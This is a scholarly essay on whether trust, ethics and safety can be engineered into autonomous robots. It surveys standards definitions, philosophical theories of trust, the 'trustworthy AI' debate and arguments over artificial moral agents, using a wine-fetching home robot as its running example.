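# Whether trust and ethics can be engineered into autonomous systems

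## What it would mean to design trust, ethics or safety into a robot

Robots now work in homes, hospitals and streets, among people who have no training in handling them. Engineers know a good deal about making these robots less dangerous. For example, they can limit the force of a gripper, or fit a sensor that stops a moving base when someone steps in front of it. Roboticists, philosophers, psychologists and the committees that write technical standards disagree about whether engineers can also make a robot that people will trust, or one that behaves ethically. The dispute is partly about facts, but it also arises because people use the words "trust", "ethics" and "safety" for different things.

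A domestic example helps to distinguish trust, ethics and safety. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) describe an elderly person at home who wants a fourth glass of wine and asks a robot to fetch it. They use the case to show how hard it is to tell a good robot from a bad one. If the robot brings the wine, it does what its user asked but contributes to a poor choice about health.

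When a person asks a robot to fetch a glass of wine, safety concerns whether the robot can cross the room without hitting anyone and put the glass down without spilling it. Trust concerns whether the person will count on the robot, and trustworthiness concerns whether they would be right to. Ethics concerns whether the robot should fetch the wine at all. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A robot with a steady arm can keep pouring for someone whose doctor has told them to stop drinking, and a person can trust a robot that often spills.

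### What makers can specify and check

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. The robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", and a later draft (ISO, 2025) keeps that wording. The machine doesn't need purposes of its own to meet this definition, since somebody else intended the tasks. At a 2019 seminar reported in *Ethics and Trust* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2019), the roboticist Raja Chatila added that autonomy is specific to given tasks in a given domain, and that the system must cope with changes inside that domain. The wine robot, for example, may be autonomous in the kitchen but not in the garden.

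A design property is a feature that makers can specify, build in and check in the finished machine. ISO distinguishes two kinds of checking: verification confirms, by objective evidence, that the machine meets its requirements, and validation confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Makers can easily do all of this for a limit on grip force. They write down a number, choose a motor and controller to suit, and press the finished gripper against a gauge. They would have trouble even specifying that a robot should fetch wine only when it ought to.

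Engineers are used to treating reliability this way. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has two entries for the term. The entry *reliability* (2015) defines it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. The entry for *reliability* as a measure defines it as the probability of performing as required over that interval, with the symbol R(t) when the interval runs from zero to t.

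The IEC allows the interval to be measured in distance or operating cycles as well as time. For the wine robot, a natural unit is one delivery. Suppose it spills one glass in a thousand, and each delivery is independent of the last. The probability of n deliveries in a row without a spill is then R(n) = 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90% for a hundred glasses and 37% for a thousand. Reliability also depends on the conditions, so a figure measured on a level laboratory floor may not hold in a flat with rugs and a cat. R(n) doesn't measure whether the robot should have served the wine, so a person's fortieth glass counts as a success if it arrives unspilled.

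### Safety as a limit on risk

A robot can fail without causing harm, for example by stopping in a hall, and it can cause harm while working exactly as its makers required, so safety has its own definition. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values.

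A safe robot can therefore still cause harm. The guide treats the popular belief that safety means protection from all hazards as a misunderstanding, and it advises drafters to avoid using "safety" as an adjective where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

The guide also sets out a procedure in which designers identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones, then the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. They list the hazards, estimate the risk from each, and reduce any that is too high to a tolerable level. They change the design itself first, then add guards and protective devices, and only then turn to warnings and instructions, because guards can fail and users may ignore what they read. For a home robot, that could mean making the arm too weak to bruise anyone, then adding a sensor that stops it on contact, and finally including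 a safety leaflet.

A safety engineer could also list the wine as a hazard, because harm includes damage to health and foreseeable misuse explicitly includes the predictable behaviour of elderly users. The engineer could then limit the robot to serving three glasses a day and test that the limit holds. But somebody has to choose the number, and the guide's appeal to the values of society gives them little help, because people disagree about how much to protect an adult from their own choices. Engineers can enforce a limit once they have one, but that leaves open the ethical question of whether this person's wish should outweigh it this evening.

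### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude of the person who trusts, and trustworthiness as a property of whoever or whatever is trusted. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires. In the encyclopedia's example, people who rely on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but it has not betrayed them.

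Researchers who work with robots often use definitions that leave out the addition. Carli and Najjar (2021) cite two in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*. One, common in AI research, defines trust as the subjective probability that another agent will perform an action on which one's welfare depends. The other, from the study of human-robot interaction, defines it as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Under either definition, a person can trust a robot to bring the wine.

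Trustworthiness is whatever in the trusted party makes trust warranted, and trust can be warranted in more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls trust justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party really is trustworthy. Someone whose robot has served perfectly for a year has good evidence for trusting it, even if a wrist joint is about to fail. Calibrated trust matches what the machine can do, and overtrust exceeds it. For example, a person used to prompt, steady service might start to assume that the robot would never bring a drink that clashes with their medication, even though nobody has told it which medicines they take.

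Carli and Najjar argue that trustworthiness is a design property and trust is not. Makers can alter and measure a machine's features, but two people with different histories may react to the same robot in opposite ways, and one of them may distrust a robot that meets every technical standard. *Towards a Policy-as-a-Service Framework to Enable Compliant, Trustworthy AI and HRI Systems* (2020) argues instead that trust itself must become "a practical design consideration". The disagreement is partly over terminology, because the proposal would measure facts about the machine and its setting. It would use physical, legal, social and policy performance as proxies for trust, so that operators can predict how trustworthy a system will be.

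A harder disagreement is about what trustworthiness includes. Carli and Najjar tie it to competence and efficiency, which engineers can test. At the 2019 seminar, the psychologist Bertram Malle presented evidence that ordinary people's idea of trust is broader. He distinguished capacity trust, the belief that an agent is capable and reliable, from moral trust, the belief that it is sincere and ethical. The person in the armchair may be sure that the robot can carry a glass but doubt its honesty when it reports that the bottle is empty.

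### Ethics for makers and ethics for machines

The roboticist Alan Winfield, who has built experimental ethical robots, distinguishes two fields: "Robot ethics are ethics for humans. Machine ethics are ethics for robots" (Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*). A company does robot ethics when it decides whether to sell a drinks-fetching robot to frail customers, whether the robot should count the drinks it serves, and whether the count should go to a relative or an insurer. Machine ethics concerns what the robot itself does when a customer asks for a drink. Some writers use "robot ethics" for both.

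A robot that does its own moral reasoning is usually called an artificial moral agent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the term for a machine that reasons morally about a situation without real-time input from a human user, and whose reasoning goes beyond decisions about safety and security. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that the field has a consistent subject. On weak versions of the idea, a machine can "have an ethics" without reflecting or even acting, which people would not normally think enough. The strong versions may not describe any machine that currently exists.

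*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 magazine article by the philosopher James Moor, gives a way to sort the weak versions from the strong ones by distinguishing four kinds of ethical agent. The last column below applies the scheme to the wine.

| Kind of agent | What puts something in this class | Moor's example | Fetching the wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | A digital watch that helps its owner to be on time | Any robot that can carry a glass |
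| Implicit ethical agent | Its makers built ethical considerations into the design, typically as safety or security features | A cash machine that checks the available funds and limits daily withdrawals | A robot with a fixed cap of three glasses |
| Explicit ethical agent | It processes ethical information about varied situations and finds reasonable resolutions when principles conflict | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories | A robot that weighs the person's wish against their health, and may decide differently on a birthday |
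| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something) | A normal adult human | A human carer |

Moor says that an explicit ethical agent acts *from* ethics, while an implicit one only acts in accordance with it. He recommended that research aim for explicit agents, because full agency was too ambitious, at least for the time being, and settling for implicit agents would mean being "content with too little". In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield counts a robot that stops when a person walks in front of it as an implicit agent, and calls that a fairly small step up from having ethical impact. He considers the step to explicit agents much bigger, and sees a "huge gulf" between explicit and full agents. A decade later, Winfield wrote that no ethical robots existed outside research.

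Moor also separates the competence to make a decision from the standing to make it. A robot might be perfectly able to work out what someone should eat next, but that person could still justifiably prefer to decide for themselves. Likewise, even if a robot judged well about the wine, it would remain an open question whether the robot should be the one to decide.

### From Asimov's laws to a research field

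Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940 because he was tired of plots in which robots destroyed their creators. He called his own robots "machines designed by engineers", and *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987) describes the three laws imprinted on their brains as engineering safeguards. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two laws. A robot ordered to fetch wine must therefore obey unless the wine would harm someone, but the laws don't specify whether a fourth glass counts as harm. Moor notes that a robot assistant that applied the first law thoroughly might interfere with many of its owner's plans, since most plans carry some risk.

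Van Wynsberghe and Robbins trace the term "machine ethics" to Waldrop's article in *AI Magazine*. The field took shape in 2005 at a symposium of the AAAI, a scholarly society for AI research. According to the AAAI's published summary, only humans had engaged in ethical reasoning until then, and the time had come for "adding an ethical dimension to at least some machines". Two of the organisers, Anderson and Anderson, later made the case to general readers in *Robot Be Good*, warning that robots that assist the elderly may face ethical dilemmas even in seemingly ordinary situations.

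### The main positions

Some researchers think makers can build ethics into a robot. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes an ethics module for machines that learn by trial and reward. A reasoning unit would infer the machine's moral obligations, and other components would guarantee that it complies. The paper acknowledges that no ethical theory is widely accepted. At the 2019 seminar, the philosopher Thomas Powers suggested a more modest version called "coded ethics". Makers would start with moral rules that people already accept in a particular setting, and add a rule whenever a new capability of the machine threatens something of moral value.

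Others hold that safety is the proper goal because machines either cannot or should not do more. Chatila gave the first reason at the same seminar, saying that ethical discernment is not merely a computational process. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the second reason. They find no good case for robots that reason morally and would call well-behaved machines "safe robots".

Other proposals focus on the people and procedures around the machine. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* asks developers to design such agents so that humans can be responsible for how they behave. Robin Murphy and David Woods similarly rewrote Asimov's first law to say that a human may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine,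 2014). In the wine example, this approach means designing an arrangement in which an identifiable person sets the robot's limit, can explain it to the person who wants the drink, and is accountable for the result.

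## Philosophical arguments over whether a machine can be trusted

If trust is reliance plus something else, machines may be unable to supply that extra element. In that case, steadier arms and better sensors won't help makers build a robot that people can trust, because a robot is the wrong kind of thing to trust.

### Betrayal and disappointment

Much of the debate goes back to Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, names this remark as one root of the now standard distinction between trust and "mere reliance". Richard Holton wrote in 1994 that a machine's failure brings only disappointment. In 1996 Karen Jones gave a reason: "one can only trust things that have wills". She was therefore happy to call an old car reliable but not trustworthy,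 in a passage quoted by Nickel (2011) in *Trust in Technological Systems*.

A person could accept Holton's claim without accepting Jones's. Psychologists could check Holton's claim, which is about how people feel after a failure, but no survey of feelings would settle Jones's, which is about what the trusted party must be like. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, connects feelings to responsibility with a distinction from Margaret Walker. People can expect *that* something will happen, and they can also expect it *of* someone, who is then responsible for doing it. For example, people expect that an alarm clock will ring, but keeping a promise is something they expect of a carer. If the carer breaks the promise, resentment makes sense because the carer has neglected a responsibility, whereas the clock has no responsibilities.

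### What is left for technology

In 2010 Nickel and two other philosophers of technology, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes, asked in what sense, if any, people can trust machines under the main theories of trust. Rational-choice theories treat trusting as a kind of bet, and Chen draws on the three philosophers' work to set out one version. Suppose a person believes that a robot will perform some action with probability m, and will risk using it only if that probability is at least n. The person trusts the robot, to degree m, when m ≥ n.

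An expected-value calculation can supply the threshold. If spilling a glass of wine on the carpet is 19 times as bad for the owner as delivering one is good, relying on the robot breaks even at m = 19/(1 + 19), or 95%. A robot that spills one glass in a thousand is 99.9% reliable, well above that threshold. But if the same robot carries heart medicine, and losing a dose is 9,999 times as bad as delivering one is good, the threshold rises to 99.99% and the robot falls short.

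This calculation is the same whether the carrier is a robot, a nurse or a dumb waiter. Nickel, Franssen and Kroes concluded that this kind of trust is in principle no different from a judgement of reliability. People can trust machines in this way, but an engineer who has already measured a machine's reliability learns nothing more from being told that it is trustworthy.

Other theories require the trusted party to have particular motives, such as goodwill towards the person who relies on it. This requirement distinguishes trust from reliance, but it also restricts trust to things that have motives. Nickel, Franssen and Kroes applied the idea to the technologies that seemed most likely to qualify: intelligent systems that interact with their users, and large arrangements of people and machines, such as, perhaps, a hospital pharmacy. They found that it didn't apply straightforwardly to either.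 Anyone who calls a technology trustworthy must therefore mean something less demanding than trustworthiness between people.

How much this argument settles depends on which theory of trust is right, and philosophers have no agreed way to find out. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that philosophers disagree about which relationships count as trust, so they can't test a theory against the same examples. Zanotti and colleagues also accept that a future machine that was a full ethical agent in Moor's sense would arguably qualify for trust. So the argument excludes machines without motives but leaves open whether all machines must lack them.

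Chen instead argues for a less demanding standard, on the grounds that AI systems have "derived intentionality". A chess program's moves are about chess because people designed and used the program for that purpose. That seems right, but a shopping list is about milk in the same derived sense, and people don't attribute goodwill to it. Chen also expects people to feel betrayed more readily as they come to depend on AI for driving, medical diagnosis and loans. Dependence can't fully explain feelings of betrayal, though, because, as Chen concedes, people who live with the threat of tornadoes don't resent them.

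### Trusting the makers

Perhaps people who say they trust a machine really trust the humans responsible for it. Joseph Pitt defended this view with the slogan that technology is "humanity at work", and Cook (2010), in *M. Ng, The technological trustworthy*, accepted the conclusion but disagreed with Pitt about what trust is. In Gloria Origgi's example, someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse trusts its builders and the officials who maintain it. Builders and officials have wills and can betray people, so the view meets both Baier's and Jones's requirements for trust.

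Nickel objects with the example of starting a car. To trust something to perform an action, a person must at least be able to rely on it for that action. A driver who turns the key relies on the ignition to fire, but can't rely on Honda's employees to fire it, because their work ended when they built the car, perhaps years ago. So the driver doesn't trust the employees to fire the ignition, and if the driver trusts anything to do it, it must be the car. The objection applies with more force to a robot that selects its own actions, since its makers have even less to do with any particular action.

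I think a defender of the makers view can accommodate this by replying that the driver relies on the car for the spark and trusts Honda to have built it with proper care. On this reading, the driver does not trust the car itself. To rule that out, Nickel needs evidence of an attitude towards the car that is more than a prediction.

Nickel's *Trust in engineering* gives the makers a larger role, describing engineers as people who "stand behind" the things that users rely on directly. It has become harder to identify these people. When the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, killing dozens of workers, people largely held the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, responsible. After Volkswagen's emissions scandal and the bridge collapse in Genoa, the public also came to distrust the companies and the government bodies that oversaw them. The owner of a home robot might struggle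 to list the firms that supplied its arm, its software and its updates.

### Does anger at a machine show trust?

According to Nickel's "entitlement account", people who trust a machine think it worth relying on and also feel entitled to its performance. Nickel looks for this second attitude in the anger people feel when, for example, a computer won't print the last chapter of a dissertation. A writer who clicks "save" at the end of the day thinks the program is *supposed* to keep the latest version. That standard comes first of all from the program's function, which is what somebody made it to do and probably advertised and sold it to do.

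Nickel argues that people's anger when a machine fails suggests that they held more than a prediction that it would work. A prediction that a machine will probably work is consistent with its failing today, so a failure should cause puzzlement at most, and a revised estimate. Nickel adds an example from Kroes. A gambler who has bet on heads isn't entitled to be angry at a coin that lands tails, but might reasonably be annoyed with a coin that a vending machine won't register, because coins are supposed to buy things but aren't supposed to land heads.

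Franssen suggested that such an entitlement is either a well-founded prediction or a claim against the manufacturer or dealer. Nickel denies that it is either, noting that people also get frustrated with their own memory, though nobody owes them a better one.

Anger is rather weak evidence for this. Nickel cites developmental research that links infants' anger to their attempts to master the physical environment. If anger is a general response to a blocked goal, people could feel it towards a tree root as easily as towards a printer. The coin example is more persuasive, because people react differently to the same object depending on what it is for. But the example relies on an intuition about when anger is appropriate, and many gamblers do get angry at dice. Nickel calls for more research on how people form such expectations.

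Nickel accepts that even if the argument works, blame and betrayal would be out of place in the case of the unsaved document. By Baier's test, the writer was still only relying on the program. Nickel describes an attitude somewhere between a forecast and trust in a friend, and whether to call it trust is largely a choice of words. Nickel also doesn't try to show that people are ultimately right to hold this attitude. Feelings of entitlement towards machines could exist without being justified, just as blame would exist even if nobody had free will.

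### Trust that people don't choose

Mark Coeckelbergh argues that people more often find themselves trusting than decide to trust, because they already live in relationships that they only partly control. He objects to accounts in which separate individuals assess each other and then decide whether to trust. Trust between humans presupposes language, freedom and social ties. A robot that only appears to have these can become a "quasi-other" in which people place "virtual trust". Zanotti and colleagues describe this trust as based on the robot's appearance of trustworthiness. Even a machine that looks nothing like a person can become part of a household's life, so that its owners come to trust it without deciding to.

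Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, also describes a form of trust that doesn't require the trusted thing to have a will. To trust something in this sense is to stop questioning whether it can perform its function. A climber who trusts a rope, for example, stops wondering whether it will hold.

Both descriptions fit daily life better than the betting model, since hardly anyone estimates m before asking for a drink. They also allow for strong feelings after a failure. Someone who has lived with a companion robot for years might well feel betrayed by it, and Coeckelbergh could take that feeling as a sign of the relationship without attributing motives to the robot. But neither description helps the owner judge whether the trust is warranted. A climber may stop thinking about a rope even though it is frayed. Coeckelbergh recognises that people may trust some robots too much, and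 suggests adjusting both people's expectations and the robots' appearance.

Observers can also mistake resignation for trust. Nickel discusses an electronic voting system in the United Arab Emirates, where only several thousand electors, appointed by the rulers' courts, could vote. A paper on the system suggested that the absence of recount requests was perhaps the clearest indicator of voter trust. Nickel objects that people who can hardly avoid a system may just be putting up with it, and that a better question is whether they would choose it over a real alternative. The same doubt applies to a care-home resident who uses a robot every day because no human carer is available.

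### Trustworthy to whom, and for what

Carli and Najjar's claim that trustworthiness is a design property assumes that makers can find it in the finished machine. In *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness*, Smart, Hall and Boniface (2022) make this doubtful by describing a terrorist who trusts a driverless car to drive into a crowd. If the car does so, it seems trustworthy to the terrorist but not to the pedestrians. If it agrees but then takes the terrorist to the police station, it seems trustworthy to the pedestrians but not to the terrorist. An inspector who examined only the car would have to choose whose perspective to take before judging whether it was trustworthy.

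Most theorists conclude that trustworthiness is a relation. On "two-place" accounts, a person or machine is trustworthy *to* somebody. "Three-place" accounts also specify what they are trusted with, since a dentist may be trustworthy with dental care but not with secrets.

Engineers have little trouble specifying what a machine is trusted to do. They already define reliability relative to a required function and given conditions, and makers validate machines for specific uses. It is harder to deal with people whose interests conflict. Suppose a father wants his robot to keep quiet about how much he drinks, and his daughter wants it to tell her. No test can show that the robot is trustworthy to both of them, so somebody has to decide whose expectations count before the testing starts.

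Smart and colleagues nevertheless defend an absolute notion of trustworthiness, because they are concerned with national identity systems, which have to serve every citizen. They compare trustworthiness to being good at making promises. People who are good at it keep their promises and don't make ones they can't keep. Similarly, a trustworthy machine either does what someone expects of it or corrects the expectation. A military drone doesn't betray enemy soldiers, because they never had reason to count on it. By the same reasoning, the driverless car should refuse the terrorist openly instead of pretending to agree.

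This gives designers a single target, but it also allows a dangerous machine to count as trustworthy. The drone is trustworthy even to the people it attacks, provided that nobody has misled them. Pedestrians expect cars not to hit them, and a warning that a car would hit them would correct that expectation without making the car less dangerous. The target can also change after a machine leaves the factory, because people's expectations of it can change.

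### The dispute over "trustworthy AI"

These arguments entered European policy when the European Commission set up an expert group on AI, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He and Coeckelbergh, also a member, later complained that the few ethicists among the group's 52 members had served as a fig leaf.

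Zanotti and colleagues reconstruct the objection as follows. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has goodwill or adheres to moral obligations towards the person who relies on it. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, so they cannot be trustworthy. On this view, they cannot be untrustworthy either, because neither term applies to them.

Freiman worries more about responsibility than about logic. When people treat an AI system as a moral agent, they assign responsibility to something that cannot bear it, and the people who design, audit and run the system escape proper scrutiny. Joanna Bryson, whom Freiman discusses, rejects the excuse that such systems are too complex for anyone to answer for. Bryson argues that institutions are also complex, yet many keep records of who did what, and that carmakers answer for their cars. Mark Ryan would replace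 the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Freiman doubts that policymakers and companies will do so, and urges scholars to study who holds power over AI and why some people distrust it. The danger Freiman describes is plausible, but Freiman gives no case in which the phrase itself let a company avoid blame.

Zanotti and colleagues reply that "reliable" leaves too much out. In the guidelines, accuracy and resistance to attack come under just one of seven requirements, and the others include human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability. Zanotti and colleagues would keep "trustworthy AI" for systems that are reliable and also meet ethical requirements like these, and they treat trust in AI as related to, but different from, trust between people. One of their examples is software for detecting skin cancer, some of which performs significantly worse on dark skin. This doesn't quite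 prove their point, because Ryan could answer that the software is simply unreliable for those patients. Their point about opacity is harder to answer, because a program could be equally accurate for everyone and still leave doctors unable to reconstruct how it reached a wrong diagnosis, or to say who is responsible.

Their proposal bases trustworthiness on design requirements instead of the motives other philosophers cite, so makers can at least partly specify it. This is a version of the thinner meaning that Nickel, Franssen and Kroes said technology would need. It also partly answers Freiman, because the requirements include accountability, but only if people who use the phrase keep those requirements in mind.

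### What a designer could build

A designer who accepts the rational-choice account can measure how often the robot succeeds under stated conditions and publish the figure, so that buyers can compare it with their own thresholds. Designers cannot apply the motive-based accounts until someone builds a machine with motives. Chen proposes a middle course for machines that learn by reward, in which designers shape the reward so that the machine responds to people's trust. A home robot might receive a larger reward for finishing a task when its owner has stopped checking on it. Engineers could test for that behaviour, though Jones could still call the robot merely reliable.

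If trust belongs to the makers, much of the design work concerns the company, which would need to record who approved each change and name a person to answer for failures. On Coeckelbergh's view, the people who design the robot's voice and body have more to do, and they may have to do it differently for different cultures. They can encourage users to form a relationship with the robot, but they can't build one into it. Smart and colleagues would want the robot to recognise requests it can't properly fulfil and tell the user so, for instance by warning that it has no record of the user's medicines. Under Zanotti and colleagues' proposal, a designer would also check that the robot understands different accents equally well and keeps its count of drinks private.

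Nickel thinks designers should give users good reasons for their trust. Writers on the subject often assume that makers need only make a product reliable and safe, and then persuade people of this by whatever means work. Nickel thinks makers should also explain what the product is and isn't for, and offer evidence that ordinary people can use. They could show that a failure would bring an effective penalty on the maker, or that an independent body that shares the user's values has staked its reputation on the product. Users can understand either kind of evidence without working out any probabilities.

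Plato's *Meno* suggests an objection to the idea that trust should rest on good reasons, since a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa gets there just as well without a justification for it. Nickel answers that respecting users means letting them make important decisions on relevant information, and that trust without good reasons is brittle. For example, someone who trusts a website with private details only because their friends have had no trouble with it may abandon it when a friend's details leak, even if the friend caused the leak by mistake. If they also know that an independent body checks the site's privacy, they have a reason to find out what happened before abandoning it.

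## Arguments for and against giving robots moral reasoning

Nickel advised makers to give people good reasons to trust a machine. Some machine ethics researchers think that a robot's ability to reason morally would be such a reason, and they have offered several other reasons for building artificial moral agents. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins collected these reasons and rejected them all. They ask why anyone should want a machine that reasons morally, not whether anyone can build one. They say there are six reasons but discuss seven, the last two of which are closely related.

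Their critique drew several replies. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) respond individually, and the eight authors often disagree with one another. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan defend explicit ethical agents, but only for some uses. In Moor's scheme, these are agents that represent ethical considerations and apply them. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, agree with the critique that nobody needs artificial moral agents, and use Aristotle's account of human action to argue that no machine could be a moral agent.

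### Inevitability

Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, two early writers on machine ethics, called artificial moral agents "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable". Robots are moving into hospitals, care homes and armies, where many decisions have moral weight. Matthias Scheutz argues more broadly that any everyday decision can become morally charged, because any choice, including doing nothing, might harm somebody.

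Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that Scheutz's test covers far too many machines. Industrial robots have killed people, and if the misuse of personal data counts as harm, even a fridge with an internet connection would need moral reasoning. They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason ethically. Similarly, the software Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether they are at risk of a heart attack. Lives may depend on Corti, but it only advises a human operator, who makes the decision.

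The philosopher Fabio Fossa answers that Corti is the wrong comparison, because it isn't autonomous. The issue arises when people fully automate a task that requires moral judgement when a human does it, for example if software answered the calls and sent the ambulances by itself. People could then forbid the system, ignore the moral side of the task, or build some moral sensitivity into the machine. Formosa and Ryan add the case of a driverless car that has no time to consult anyone in an emergency.

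But people choose whether to put such machines into use, as Sison and Redín point out, and legislators could require a human to stay in charge. Winfield also sides with the critics on this point. Formosa and Ryan themselves accept that inevitability wouldn't count in favour of anything. The weaker claim that remains is that if people give a machine a task in which moral decisions can't wait, somebody has to decide how the machine will make them. They might choose a fixed rule, so the claim doesn't show that the machine needs to reason.

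### Preventing harm

Scheutz also claims that "the only way to minimize human harm" is to build morally competent robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins respond that people already make machines safer without giving them moral reasoning. Lawnmowers have guards over their blades, lift doors have sensors that stop them closing on people, and ovens have lights to warn that the top is hot. Where a guard isn't enough, people restrict where they use the machine, as they do by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. They write that nobody proposed moral reasoning as a solution to a safety problem before machine ethicists did.

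Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object to the word "moral". Ethics is much broader than preventing injury, since it also concerns rights, freedoms and rival ideas of a good life. They argue that researchers who only want machines that don't hurt people should call them "safe robots", and that those who want something more should say what it is. They think the wrong label does damage, because a buyer who hears that a robot is moral may believe that it cares about them. That belief helps sales, but it draws the buyer into a one-sided and deceptive relationship. They borrow a phrase from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who called "moral" a linguistic "trojan horse" that brings in human concepts which have no place in a description of a computer.

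Amanda Sharkey similarly objects that researchers call robots "ethical" when the behaviour has more to do with safety. She suggests that engineers can keep trying to build robots capable of ethical behaviour, or people can avoid putting robots in situations that demand moral competence and an understanding of the people involved. She sees merit in both approaches but considers the second more responsible.

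Formosa and Ryan call the choice between safe and moral machines a false dichotomy, and describe three situations in which safety isn't enough. A robot designed only to be safe won't push anyone into a river, but it also won't rescue someone who has fallen in. A robot that distributes scarce medicine has to weigh one person's safety against another's. A robot that always makes a patient take their tablets may be doing the safest thing while overriding the patient's right to refuse. Formosa and Ryan add that a machine needs moral reasoning in these situations only if passing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow, or otherwise inappropriate.

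To illustrate the second situation, suppose a hospital robot can take its only oxygen cylinder to one of two patients. The oxygen would cut the first patient's risk of dying from 30% to 10%, and the second patient's from 90% to 75%. If the robot should save as many lives as possible on average, it should go to the first patient, since a reduction of 20 percentage points is larger than one of 15. If it should help whoever is in most danger, it should go to the second. Both rules are about safety, and better sensors or a faster motor wouldn't help determine which is right. A more capable robot might carry two cylinders, but it would eventually face the same choice with three patients.

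So choosing among harms does require moral priorities, and safety alone can't guide the robot. But that doesn't mean the robot must do the moral reasoning. A hospital committee could choose one of the two rules, and a programmer could install it. The robot would then be an implicit ethical agent, like Moor's cash machine, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins don't object to such agents.

Formosa and Ryan's own example shows how small the difference between explicit and implicit moral agents can be. They imagine a car that can't avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane, and swerves towards the smaller group because that maximises happiness. They class it as a simple explicit agent, since it represents an ethical principle and applies it to new situations. But a programmer could leave out happiness and write "choose the lane with fewer people", and the car would swerve in the same way.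 Alejandro Rosas, who favours artificial moral agents in the long run, thinks that cars facing such dilemmas should probably be implicit agents that simply comply with the law.

Sison and Redín answer that engineers could build a separate robot to rescue people who fall into rivers, and that the other two situations arise only if humans take themselves out of the decision, which the law could forbid. The rescue robot is a fair answer, because a machine can be built to save people without any theory of why they are worth saving. The legal answer works for medicines, where a nurse can usually be called, but it works for a braking car only by keeping the car off the road. Banning driverless cars is also a choice among harms, because they could save thousands of lives a year, as Formosa and Ryan argue.

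Fossa describes a robot that is safe but still seems to do wrong. A patient who is physically very weak but has sound judgement decides to stop eating and die, and her robot carer keeps feeding her, gently and without injuring her. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can accept that something is wrong here, since they insist that ethics is more than safety. They might add that the makers should have programmed the robot to stop when a patient refuses food. That rule would be too simple, because some patients refuse food when they are confused, but the robot could call a doctor to judge whether this patient is confused. The meal can wait for the doctor, so this case also does not show that the robot should decide for itself.

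Poulsen would combine the two approaches. An autonomous wheelchair could have sensors that stop it before a collision, and could also let an impatient user take over the steering, out of respect for their independence. If the user were about to hit someone, the wheelchair would lock them out of the controls. Safety comes first in this design, and ethical decisions happen within the limits it sets. Putting safety first is sensible for a wheelchair, but it is itself a moral choice. In Fossa's case, a robot that ranked physical wellbeing above everything else might well keep feeding the patient.

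Most of these replies don't refute the complaint about labels. Winfield objects that preventing harm can be a moral act. Someone who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole keeps the child safe, but also acts out of care for her. Winfield says this intention makes the act ethical, but concedes that robots have no intentions and attributes the good intentions to their designers. If so, praising the designers would be more accurate than calling the robot moral. Erica Neely has a better answer to the worry about deception. She argues that utilitarian and Kantian ethics don't require an agent to have feelings, so a machine could follow either without anyone claiming that it cares.

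### Complexity

Allen and his co-authors argued that as machines work in more varied settings, they will need "ethical subroutines" of their own, because engineers won't be able to anticipate every situation. This is an argument for explicit moral reasoning, since a committee's fixed list of rules might not cover the situations a robot meets.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict the setting in which a machine operates. The designers of AlphaGo can't predict its next move, but nobody gets hurt because all it can do is play the board game Go. Robbins later developed this idea under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, encloses the job of washing dishes in a box, which avoids the problems of a humanoid robot that might hit someone while reaching for a plate.

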